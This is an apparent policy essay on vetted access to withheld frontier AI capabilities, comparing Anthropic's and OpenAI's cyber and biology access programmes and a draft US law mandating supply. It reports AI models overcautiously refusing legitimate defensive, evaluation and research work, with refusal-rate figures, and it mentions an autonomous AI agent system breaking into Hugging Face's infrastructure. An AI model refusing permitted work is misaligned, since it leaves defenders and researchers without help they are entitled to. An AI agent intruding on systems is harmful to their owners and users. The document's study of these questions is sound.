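# Permission and supply: vetted access to withheld frontier AI capabilities

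## What is withheld, who wants it, and how permission differs from supply

Vetted access means giving selected people and organisations AI capabilities that a model's provider withholds from ordinary users. The provider is the company that develops the model and controls who can use it. Providers use vetted access mainly in cybersecurity, where a model that finds software flaws can help the software's owner or an intruder, and in biology, where knowledge about pathogens can be used for medicine or weapons. Applicants have to satisfy the provider about their identity, purpose and security. The policy dispute is about the people who qualify. Permission means only that no government or provider rule forbids them access, while supply means that the provider gives them access that works. Some people want to make supply a legal duty.

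Permission to use a withheld AI model does not guarantee supply, as the open-source program curl shows. curl transfers data over the internet and runs inside phones, cars, televisions and servers. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion in *curl up 2026 summary* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026). In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it judged too good at finding security flaws for public release, and offered it to open-source projects through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg accepted and signed the contract, and no law barred him from using the model, so he had permission. But he wrote on daniel.haxx.se that weeks went by without access and that he heard of a hiccup somewhere. Eventually somebody who already had access ran the model over curl's code and sent him the results.

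Stenberg did not much mind. The report he received covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's security team accepted one, which was of low severity. He saw no evidence that Mythos went much beyond the AI tools he was already using, which had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, though he said it might do better on other code. curl is also better placed than most projects, because Stenberg is paid to work on it full time. IT Brew's *The challenge of continuity in open-source development* (2026) reports that six in ten of the more than 400 maintainers polled by the security company Tidelift in 2024 called themselves unpaid hobbyists. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a list of 23 critical projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers; Paul Eggert maintains the time-zone file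 that Linux-based systems rely on, without pay. A volunteer who signed the same contract as Stenberg would have to follow up on it in their spare time.

### Three ways to withhold a capability

A provider can withhold a whole model. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only as a research preview to participants in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing critical software. Anthropic calls Mythos Preview a general-purpose model and attributes its strength in security to its broader skill at understanding and changing complex code. People outside the programme therefore could not use it for ordinary programming or for finding bugs.

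Delay is a milder form of withholding. *Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 forum post about researchers outside the AI companies, ranks non-release as the most serious cause of the gap between insiders and outsiders, followed by the lag between internal and public release. A fixed lag puts outsiders further behind as progress speeds up. The post illustrates this with figures from a forecasting model. In June 2028, the best internal AI speeds up software research 2.8-fold, compared with perhaps 2-fold for someone whose access is three months behind. By February 2029, the figures are 84-fold and 9-fold. These are guesses, and the author expects them to overstate the gap for work other than software, but a widening gap follows from the assumption that progress accelerates.

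The second method is to sell the model but have it refuse certain requests. OpenAI trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests and uses automated monitors, called classifiers, to look for signs of suspicious cyber activity. *Trusted Access for Cyber*, which sets out OpenAI's vetting scheme for security work, acknowledges that these measures may also affect legitimate developers and security professionals.

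In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. To reconstruct what the intruder had done, the response team had to feed a language model more than 17,000 logged events, which included real attack commands and exploit code. The team first tried commercial models, but these blocked the requests because their guardrails could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the episode as a reason for defenders to keep such a model ready, but says explicitly that it is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

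Third, a provider can sell a model's answers while refusing any deeper access to the model. Deeper access includes a version with the safeguards off, fine-tuning (further training on the user's own examples), and a view of the internals (the numerical states that the network computes while producing an answer). Few ordinary customers would miss this access, but without it people who study AI models may be unable to do their work at all.

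Providers have also begun to share a model's findings without giving access to the model. Anthropic's Claude Security scans a customer's own code with Mythos 5 and returns detailed findings "without exposing the model itself", according to the company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. curl joined a similar service for open-source projects, OSS Scanner, in the autumn of 2026. The first delivery, on 5 November, contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities. According to daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five, all low severity, and classed 36 as plain bugs, three as not bugs and one as wrong. A maintainer may be content with findings rather than access to the model, and Stenberg had called the distinction unimportant when he accepted the earlier scan. But the provider decides which model to run and how often, and the user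 cannot ask the model follow-up questions.

### Who asks, and for what

Cyber defenders want a model that will do things that look like attacks. To check that a patch works, a defender may need to build the exploit that the patch should stop. When OpenAI introduced a more permissive model in April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that earlier models had refused to answer such dual-use questions for some of OpenAI's security partners. Defenders' needs also differ. The Next Web describes how OpenAI later divided Daybreak, its cyber-defence programme, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue, where most defenders can start, offers general models without the system-level cyber guardrails, for tasks such as code review, malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red offers models trained specially for exploit validation and authorised security testing.

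Benign and dangerous requests also overlap in the life sciences, since a question about how a virus spreads can come from a vaccine group or from somebody planning harm. Much less is on record about what life scientists ask for and what they get. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one, mentions a vetting route for life-science researchers that Anthropic runs with the US government, and says that as of September 2026 only US organisations could obtain Mythos 5.1.

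External evaluators, the independent bodies that test models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, need to see what a model can do without restrictions. If a model refuses a test question, the evaluator learns little about whether it could have answered. In the discussion under *Model access for third-parties*, a staff member of the evaluation organisation METR wrote that permanent safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's general-release model of the Mythos class, would badly hamper METR's efforts to measure how well AI does AI research. METR did get a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails for its pre-release tests. Apollo Research, another evaluator, had no such version of Fable at the time. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks providers to give evaluators "appropriate access", but the British defence think tank RUSI points out in *Gatekeeping the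 Frontier* that the code does not define the term.

Academic safety researchers want access for two different reasons, as a commenter on the same forum post points out. Some want to use the best model as a fast assistant, and ordinary access to the newest release is mostly enough for that. Others want to study the model itself, which requires fine-tuning, access to its internals, and the ability to write the opening words of its reply and see how it continues. The post's author doubted that safeguards would hold researchers back much. Several commenters disagreed from experience. One said that cyber safeguards had become a huge problem for work on AI control, the study of how to keep an untrustworthy AI system from doing damage. Another said that Fable regularly blocked conceptual work that involved no hacking. These are anecdotes from a small group, though they come from people who do this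 work.

High-need users are those whose lack of access risks serious harm to themselves or others, such as hospitals, water utilities and maintainers of widely used software libraries. That risk is the basis of their claim to access, but many of them have few security staff to use a powerful model. Timing also matters more to them than to anyone else. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* quotes a security consultant who credits Daybreak Blue with closing the gap that Hugging Face's responders faced. Daybreak Blue can do this only for teams that enrol before an attack, because an intrusion that unfolds over a weekend leaves no time to apply.

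### From permission to use

A qualified user benefits from a withheld capability only if five conditions are met: no rule forbids access, the provider offers it, the provider admits the applicant, the applicant's institution clears the use, and work begins. People drop out along the way, and the losses compound. The numbers in the table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Step | Who decides | People left (invented) | Share who get through |
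|---|---|---|---|
| No rule forbids access | Government and provider | 1,000 eligible | |
| The provider offers access and users apply | Provider, then user | 400 | 40% |
| The provider admits the applicant | Provider | 200 | 50% |
| The institution clears the use | Employer, university or hospital | 125 | 62.5% |
| Work begins | User | 100 | 80% |

Uptake, the share of eligible people who use the access, is the product of the four rates: 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.1, or one in ten, although no single rate looks disastrous. If a law made the provider admit all 400 applicants and the other rates stayed the same, 200 people would use the access instead of 100. Helping people apply would have the same effect, without compelling anyone, if it raised applications from 400 to 800. If instead institutions cleared every admitted user, the total would rise only to 160. In practice the other rates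 would change, since the applicants a provider now rejects may also be the ones whose institutions would be reluctant to clear them. But the calculation shows why a remedy aimed at one step can achieve less than expected.

Each step has failed, or come close to failing, in a real case. Permission was withdrawn on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. According to RUSI, the company cut off every customer to be sure of complying. At the admission step, a user complained on OpenAI's forum that Trusted Access for Cyber had turned him away after he passed the identity check. The reply in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, apparently from OpenAI's support staff, was that the scheme allowed no retries or appeals. This is a single complaint, and the user suspected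 a software fault. Stenberg got as far as a signed contract but stalled before getting a working account. The fourth step is known as the authorization gap, where someone has been granted access but still needs to be free to use it under their own institution's rules.

Even using a withheld model does not guarantee a benefit. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that verification, disclosure and patching now limit progress. By then, Stenberg's team was receiving more than one security report a day, double the 2025 rate. More findings could add to such a team's burden, and another paid developer might help it more than access to the model.

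### How withholding became normal

Developers controlled the release of AI models before the present dispute. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in stages, worried that people would use it for disinformation. In 2022 Toby Shevlane named the general approach structured access, in which a developer lets people use a model without publishing it, and controls what they can do with it and their ability to copy or alter it. In 2023 Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager classified the types of access that outside researchers need for different lines of work.

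In 2025, cybersecurity policy researchers proposed differential access, which means shaping access in one of three ways so that defenders gain more than attackers. They objected that developers were deciding what to restrict based on the harm a capability could do, without asking whether defenders could safely adopt it.

- **Promote Access** suits lower-risk capabilities. The provider opens them widely and pushes their adoption, for instance with early access or financial incentives.
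- **Manage Access** suits the middle range. The provider checks who its users are, controls which functions each can reach, and favours defenders whose work protects others, such as software suppliers.
- **Deny by Default** is for the most dangerous capabilities. A select few get in, under close monitoring, and others may benefit through weaker derived tools or through tests that the model's operator runs for them.

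Defenders are supposed to receive something even under the strictest of these, but the framework is advice to developers and doesn't entitle defenders to anything.

Until 2026 this was largely a matter of planning. *Model access for third-parties* says that before Mythos, the gap between internal and public models was small enough for outsiders to work with the best public one. Mythos came in April, followed in June by GPT-5.6 Sol, which according to The Next Web was at first available only to 20 government-approved partners. Two leading providers had thus restricted access to their strongest models within three months. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers will likely need the most advanced cyber tools. It says general release must wait for safeguards that, to the company's knowledge, no developer has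 yet built. Even if only 200,000 need access, the project's roughly 50 partners in May were one in 4,000 of them, although some of those partners secure software that a great many others use.

There are four competing proposals for closing that gap. Advocates of voluntary supply want providers to keep choosing recipients through their own programmes, because providers know their models best and can widen access as safeguards improve. Supporters of a legal duty to supply want the law to make providers serve every user who meets stated conditions, and a US draft of such a law already exists. Those who favour public funding and support think the main obstacle is that users lack money, staff and institutional clearance, and would spend on fixing this before compelling anyone. Proponents of government control consider the strongest capabilities a national security matter and want the state to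 decide who gets access.

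## The case for voluntary supply and how company access programmes work

By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran one vetted access programme for cyber defenders and another for life scientists, although no law required them to. These programmes are the main evidence for voluntary supply. The first argument for it is that a provider has tested its own model and can measure what each safeguard holds back. The provider also takes much of the blame for misuse, which is a reason to let it choose whom to trust. It can widen or close access within days, while a legislature needs months or years. Legitimate users also bring revenue and improve the provider's reputation, so it should want to admit them without being forced.

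OpenAI also argues against limiting access to a select few. It does not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and would rather check users and their purposes by automated, more objective means than by manual decisions, so that as many legitimate defenders as possible get access. According to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*, the company considers it a mistake to treat these systems as too dangerous for wide defensive use, or to restrict them to a limited group of approved partners. OpenAI wants trusted defenders to get the tools faster than attackers can adapt.

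This argument depends on how quickly attackers catch up. When OpenAI launched its programme, it predicted that many providers would soon offer models with frontier cyber capability widely, some with open weights. If that is right, a short list of approved partners wastes defenders' brief lead. If attackers remain behind for years, a short list does less harm, and every extra user adds an account that a criminal might steal. Anthropic began with a short list and OpenAI with an application form, but by the autumn of 2026 both had a fairly open lower tier and a narrow upper one.

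### Project Glasswing: access by invitation

Anthropic itself chose the first users of Claude Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) called the project a departure from how companies had previously released proprietary frontier models. Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, which could scan open-source code as well as their own. Anthropic justified acting quickly by predicting that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely.

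Participants could draw on usage credits worth as much as $100 million in total, and Anthropic also pledged $4 million to groups that work on open-source security. The credits would come to up to $2 million each if split equally among 50 partners. The vendor blog WaveSpeed lists the price of access as $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). On 2 June 2026, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations, which had to meet its security requirements.

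An invitation list is quick to set up because the provider needs no process for vetting organisations it does not know. It also favours those it already knows. Most of the launch partners are large technology companies, and a project such as curl depended on the Linux Foundation to pass the offer on. Starting with these partners is defensible as a first step because their software reaches billions of people, but it leaves unknown applicants with no way to get access.

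### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic opened an application route in mid-April 2026, judging by the dates in AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter. At first the route only relaxed the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet, models that anyone can buy. On 6 October Anthropic added Mythos and divided the programme into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the tiers as of early December.

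Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and checking suspected flaws. Individuals can apply, including open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters, who look for flaws in return for rewards. Red Team Access is for organisations whose staff attack systems with the owner's consent to find weaknesses, and it allows up to 75 users. Specialized Access allows up to 25 users and covers authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfers. Anthropic thinks Defense Access suits most infrastructure operators, and operating a power grid does not in itself qualify a company for Specialized Access.

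The checks get stricter with each tier. An individual shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes the security work. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. It also attests that its staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys (the codes software uses to call the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December, Anthropic requires a login method that resists phishing and no longer accepts long-lived keys.

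For Red Team Access, the organisation must also attest to background checks, devices under its own control and limits on outbound network traffic. It must prove that it does security testing, which an established firm can do with one item, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without such evidence needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive-security certificates, and a client reference or redacted document from the past year. Anthropic says that meeting these conditions does not guarantee approval. It reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government, and applicants must explain which activities they cannot do under Red Team Access.

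Approved users get models whose cyber safeguards interrupt them less, though the models still refuse some permitted work. The biology safeguards do not change. By default the approval covers only the user's own code and systems, so a security firm needs a second approval before it can serve clients. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which customers see only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, and for defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model. These rules matter to a hospital or water utility that hires a security contractor, because it may have no other way to get the capability.

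Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. By default, its staff may review what the automated monitors flag. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the standard retention period for Mythos models as 30 days. Organisations that already have an exemption can use the programme internally without retention. Anthropic is also preparing a system that will keep the data in cloud storage that the customer controls.

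With Mythos 5.2, a million input tokens cost at least $8 and a million output tokens at least $40, about a third of the price that WaveSpeed gives for Mythos Preview. At these rates, a hypothetical scan of a large codebase that reads 20 million tokens and writes 2 million would cost $240 with Mythos 5.2 and $750 with Mythos Preview. Subscribers to Pro, one of the plans open to individuals, pay for Mythos on top of their subscription.

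Under an October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company may find an organisation ineligible if its main business falls outside defence against attacks or if Anthropic cannot confirm its identity. Anthropic also considers the country's legal environment, including the risk that somebody could divert the capability or compel the user to hand over access. It is more cautious with organisations that primarily serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

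### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. In April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, it added tiers for people willing to do more to prove they were defenders. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states the principle that advanced capabilities should reach defenders broadly, but access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards. Two weeks later OpenAI restricted its own cyber model to verified defenders. It had previously criticised Anthropic for limiting Mythos, according to a TechCrunch headline quoted by AppSec Santa.

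The two positions contradict each other less than the headline suggests, since OpenAI had objected to limiting access to a short list of partners and still let anyone apply. But admitting applicants only after a check is also a restriction, and how much it matters in practice depends on how many legitimate applicants pass.

By August, many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported. OpenAI responded by dividing Daybreak into Blue and Red. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) the company measured how often each arrangement answered requests for advanced attack techniques, such as chaining several exploits together or bypassing a login:

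- GPT-5.6 Sol with its ordinary safeguards answered 1.5% of them.
- The same model under Daybreak Blue answered 2.0%.
- GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialised model, answered 57.3%.
- GPT-5.6-Cyber under Daybreak Red answered 95.0%.

Daybreak Blue removes the outer filter that screens requests, but the model's own training still makes it refuse nearly all of these requests. A defender who needs a working exploit to test a patch could therefore pass the check for Blue and get almost no extra help with that task. The test does not cover incident response or code review, which OpenAI recommends Blue for. It also measures whether the model responds, not whether the response works.

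The newest models are harder to get. Axios reported in September that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, to a small group of testers. By the end of November, OpenAI offered Astra with reduced refusals to organisations approved for Daybreak Red, and to their Blue users. Other Blue users got Astra with its standard safeguards, but GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with relaxed ones. OpenAI therefore widened access to Astra in about three months, though the version with reduced refusals may not include everything the testers had. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, Blue users need Red access themselves, even if their organisation is approved for Red. GPT-6 Cyber, the latest specialised model, requires a further approval.

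Adults can apply for Blue as individuals. Biometric Update lists a government ID check, know-your-customer checks like those at banks, and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. OpenAI says individuals also need an eligible paid plan and a physical security key. It does not offer Daybreak in every region. Red is for organisations, with some exceptions for individuals. An organisation describes its security capabilities and the work it wants to do. OpenAI then weighs the organisation's identity, the risk, the intended use and the organisation's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem. The last criterion favours a security vendor or the maintainer of a widely used library over a hospital that protects only itself.

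Approval does not exempt customers from data retention, and they may not use Daybreak to serve their own clients. A separate partner programme lets approved security companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco build OpenAI's cyber capabilities into their products, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. In a narrower version for government work, OpenAI limits contractors to the approved public mission and rules out use for general corporate security.

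### Programmes for life scientists

Access for biology has opened more slowly. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* was for select institutions that already had service agreements with the company. In describing the programme, OpenAI acknowledged that its standard safeguards could significantly hinder researchers doing beneficial work. Its current application, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, is open to organisations without an existing agreement, and those accepted can use the company's mainline models for approved research. Applicants must show who they are, that they belong to the organisation and may act for it, and that the research fits its mission.

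The terms also address insider risk, referring to channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who monitors use. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. A large drug company probably has most of this in place, but a university laboratory would need its administration to provide it, which is one way the authorization gap arises. Organisations that want OpenAI's most capable biology models apply separately for GPT-Rosalind.

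Anthropic at first kept biologists and chemists on its Opus-class models, because the stronger Fable blocked professional biology and drug development queries. Meanwhile, it was setting up a programme with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models, and had enrolled the first participants. In September Anthropic was still promising in *Made with Fable 5.1* to open enrolment "soon", and IntuitionLabs described the Life Sciences Verification Program as invite-only. By late November Anthropic was inviting researchers to apply.

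The company also reduced the number of people who need vetting. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in the company's own testing, an August update led to about 85% fewer cases in which a biology question sent the user to a weaker model. Most of the benefit goes to people with everyday health and educational questions. For a rare-disease programme, Anthropic offered research credits and said projects likely to run into its biology filters might be eligible for exemptions.

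Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic reports that Fable scores 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, so by this measure scientists without vetted access lose very little. But the benchmark covers science in general, and the average scores could be this close even if the safeguards blocked all of the few questions a virologist needs answered.

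The table compares the programmes as they stood in late November and early December 2026, and shows Glasswing as it was before its members began moving to the Cyber Verification Program.

| Programme | Who can get in | Main checks | What the user receives | Data rules and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Project Glasswing | Invited organisations | Security requirements | Mythos Preview and usage credits | Defensive work on own and open-source code |
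| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity, description of work, login security | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with relaxed cyber safeguards | Data retention; own systems only by default |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Also proof of professional testing and background checks | The same models, for authorised attacks | Data retention; 75 users |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations testing critical systems | Also in-depth review with the US government | The same models, for the highest-risk testing | Data retention; 25 users |
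| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science researchers | Vetting developed with the US government | Mythos for advanced biology | 30-day retention by default |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations, governments and adult individuals | Identity and intended use; security key for individuals | Fewer refusals on some general models | Retention exemption not included; own or authorised systems |
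| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations, with some individual exceptions | Organisation, work, risk and wider benefit | Specialised cyber models; fewer refusals on Astra | As Blue; GPT-6 Cyber needs further approval |
| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | Identity, research purpose, insider-risk controls | Mainline models; separate application for GPT-Rosalind | Approved research only; 24-hour reporting of misuse |

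### The results that providers claim

Besides Glasswing's total of more than ten thousand serious flaws, Mozilla reported 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, and Cloudflare reported 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. These figures can't be used to rank the two companies, because Mozilla's counts vulnerabilities, which an attacker might use, while most of Cloudflare's bugs were less serious. The counts also don't show how many of the flaws an older tool would have caught. At curl, the maintainers accepted only one of the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities after checking them. Anthropic's partners probably did find many real flaws, but the counts don't measure how many attacks finding them prevented or how much worse off comparable organisations were without access.

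OpenAI's most specific claims concern work by its own staff. They used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and Google fixed the reported vulnerability. OpenAI also claims to have found more than 400 flaws in a popular operating system kernel that could give an attacker higher privileges, three critical flaws in a popular database and at least five vulnerabilities in a mobile operating system. The V8 case is good evidence that the model can find serious bugs, since Google accepted the result. But the people who found the bugs work for OpenAI, so the case provides no evidence about the access programme.

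The evidence from outside users is mainly testimonials from customers OpenAI chose to quote. The technology chief of SpecterOps, a security company with early access, said the model took less than a day to do work that earlier models had failed to do in several weeks of on-and-off attempts. OpenAI's own tests were more mixed. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the general GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws and writing them up, which the company attributes to shorter, less detailed reports. Daybreak Blue may therefore serve some defenders better than the tier above it.

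### What the provider knows and how fast it can act

The programmes support the claim that providers know their models. Only OpenAI could have measured so directly that removing one layer of safeguards raises the answer rate on advanced attack requests from 1.5% to 2.0%. To vet applicants, however, Anthropic relies on public registers, professional certificates and third-party accreditations, and, in its most sensitive tier, on the US government. An independent body could check most of this evidence just as well. Providers' knowledge is therefore a stronger argument for letting them control what each tier can do than for letting them decide who gets access.

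The claim about speed also has good support. In October, Anthropic aimed to answer applications within seven business days. By early December the target for Defense Access was two days, and the company was accepting applications for defensive products that it had refused to consider two months earlier. It also removed the vetting requirement for discovering vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1, though not for developing exploits. A statute that fixed tiers and models in April 2026 would have been out of date by the summer. But a statute could instead set general conditions and let the provider decide which models to include, so the need for speed is a stronger argument against detailed rules than against general ones.

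Providers can close access as quickly as they open it. In August OpenAI announced that approved individuals could get access to Red as well as Blue, but by the end of November individuals could no longer apply for Red. Some individual Blue users lost access through a technical error, which OpenAI admitted, and had to apply again.

### Which users a provider has reason to supply

Providers hardly need a law to make them want large companies and security vendors as customers. These companies buy the enterprise or API accounts that Anthropic requires for Red Team Access, and they often have certificates and public records that make them easy to vet. They also advertise their admission, which promotes both the vendor and the provider. SecurityBrief quotes the product chief of ArmorCode, a security company, as saying that verified access lets its teams reason about attack paths as deeply as an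 adversary would.

Competition helps some individuals. The user whom OpenAI turned away after a successful identity check wrote in *Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* that Anthropic's programme had verified him at once. Only the missing approval kept him from buying OpenAI's larger coding subscription, so OpenAI had a direct financial reason to fix his problem. But he said that its support staff told him they could do nothing. One subscription may be worth less than it costs to have someone investigate a case.

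Open-source maintainers pay providers little, but those who look after famous projects bring publicity, and their work is easy to check because it is public. Providers have spent money on them. Developments Today's *A cyber defense program built around controlled access* reports that OpenAI announced $10 million in API credits for defenders, and ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* reports that open-source projects can apply to a fund called 0xDAF for help with repairs. Credits cost a provider less than their face value when it charges more for a token than the token costs to produce, and the recipient can spend them only on that provider's models. The maintainer of an obscure library that thousands of products depend on is just as easy to vet, but helping that person brings little publicity.

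Providers have the least incentive to supply small hospitals and utilities, which have little to spend and rarely publish security research. These organisations also have fewer staff, which makes the security conditions harder to meet. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to ask for subsidised access, but does not guarantee funding, a model or a date. A provider may still want to help, since an attack on a hospital carried out with its model would severely damage its reputation. But that risk gives it a stronger reason to keep the model away from attackers than to equip any particular hospital.

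Small developers who use a model through another company's product can also be left waiting because neither company has verified them. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a developer of security software complained that Claude Opus 4.8 blocked most of his prompts. Anthropic's form referred him to Cursor, which replied that verification was in progress and would come first to enterprise teams. Anthropic now accepts applications through third-party platforms, but the platform has to provide the link.

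The incentive argument is weakest for external evaluators and academic safety researchers. They may pay little, and their findings can embarrass the company that gives them access. The cyber programmes were not designed for them either. Anthropic's relaxes only cyber safeguards, which does not help someone measure how well a model does AI research, and OpenAI restricts Daybreak to authorised defensive security work. Providers do sometimes give evaluators access, as OpenAI did with METR. A provider that wants a credible safety assessment has reason to do so, but it also has reason to prefer evaluators it expects to be lenient.

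Vetting even attractive customers costs money. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access within two weeks but says that high demand is slowing reviews. Revenue from the waiting customers gives it a reason to hire more reviewers. But reviewing an applicant who will spend little may cost more than it brings in.

### Who makes the final decision

The provider decides who gets access in every programme, though for some applicants it decides together with the US government. OpenAI states that neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees access to Daybreak. Its support staff cannot override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply, but it promises no review by anyone outside the company.

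Companies can still restrict or end a customer's access after admitting them. The contract for Trusted Access for Cyber allows OpenAI to take any action it considers necessary "in its sole discretion" to protect its services "or its business", including adding new conditions or ending access without a refund. The biology terms give OpenAI the same power. They also let it change the terms by posting a new version, which customers accept by continuing to use the programme. In October Anthropic reserved the right to review, narrow or withdraw access without specifying grounds. By December it had tied that right to activity that violates its policies, while keeping the judgement "in our sole discretion". This is better for customers than OpenAI's term because it at least gives a reason for losing access.

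OpenAI's contracts also weaken the claim that the provider should choose who gets access because it answers for misuse. If someone uses a customer's approved credentials to break the programme's terms and a third party claims damages, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs. The cyber contract removes the usual cap on that customer's liability, except for government bodies that cannot legally agree to cover those costs. OpenAI still faces public anger and any penalties the law imposes on it directly. But a small utility that signs takes on an open-ended financial risk in return for access that OpenAI can end at any time.

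## The case for a legal duty to supply

A legal duty to supply would limit the provider's freedom to refuse or remove users. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, included such a duty in a U.S. House discussion draft dated 2 June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Section 311 would require large AI developers to provide model access to maintainers of critical open-source software, and would authorise grants to those maintainers.

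### What section 311 would require

The main sentence puts the duty on "each developer of a covered frontier model". A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. It is covered only if it comes from a large frontier developer, meaning a company that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan correctly says that the duty falls on large frontier developers. A university or start-up that trained an equally capable model would not have this duty.

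The director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the US government's civilian cyber defence, must also determine that the model has cybersecurity or software engineering capabilities. Almost every frontier model can write code, so this condition is easy to meet. The definition doesn't require the developer to have released the model. On a plain reading, a company that kept a new model for its own staff would have to give eligible maintainers access once CISA determined that the model had these capabilities.

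Under the draft, letting outsiders use a model counts as deployment, and a developer must publish its assessments of catastrophic risk by the day it deploys a new model. Section 311 could therefore force a company to share a model it had meant to withhold and to publish its risk assessments. The section has no exception for a model that the developer considers too dangerous to share with anyone. The developer's only protection is that it may impose "reasonable controls" on access.

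Maintainers have to meet four conditions:

- Their software package is in wide use, judged by download counts, surveys or other means that CISA chooses.
- CISA has determined that the package is critical, after consulting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body.
- They need more resources to patch the package reliably, or the package would benefit materially from automated scanning by a capable model. They must also be able to make effective use of the help.
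- They are based in the United States.

CISA would write the rules for applications and eligibility. This would be the largest change from the voluntary programmes, because a provider could no longer reject a maintainer for bringing in too little money or publicity.

The conditions would still exclude some of the people the section seems meant to help. A volunteer who is behind on security reports may most need a better tool but lack the capacity to use it. The residence rule would prevent Daniel Stenberg, who lives in Sweden, from applying in his own name. Yet curl runs inside American phones and cars, so a flaw in it endangers American users wherever its maintainer lives. An American organisation or co-maintainer might be able to apply on curl's behalf. Congress may still prefer recipients whom American courts can reach if they misuse a model.

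The draft does not define access, either in section 311 or in its general definitions. Access could mean an ordinary account, an account with relaxed safeguards, or the results of a scan that the provider runs. Results alone probably would not be enough, since the text requires access to the model. But it does not require the provider to relax any safeguards. A provider could give access to a model that refuses almost all advanced attack requests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in OpenAI's own test, and claim to have complied.

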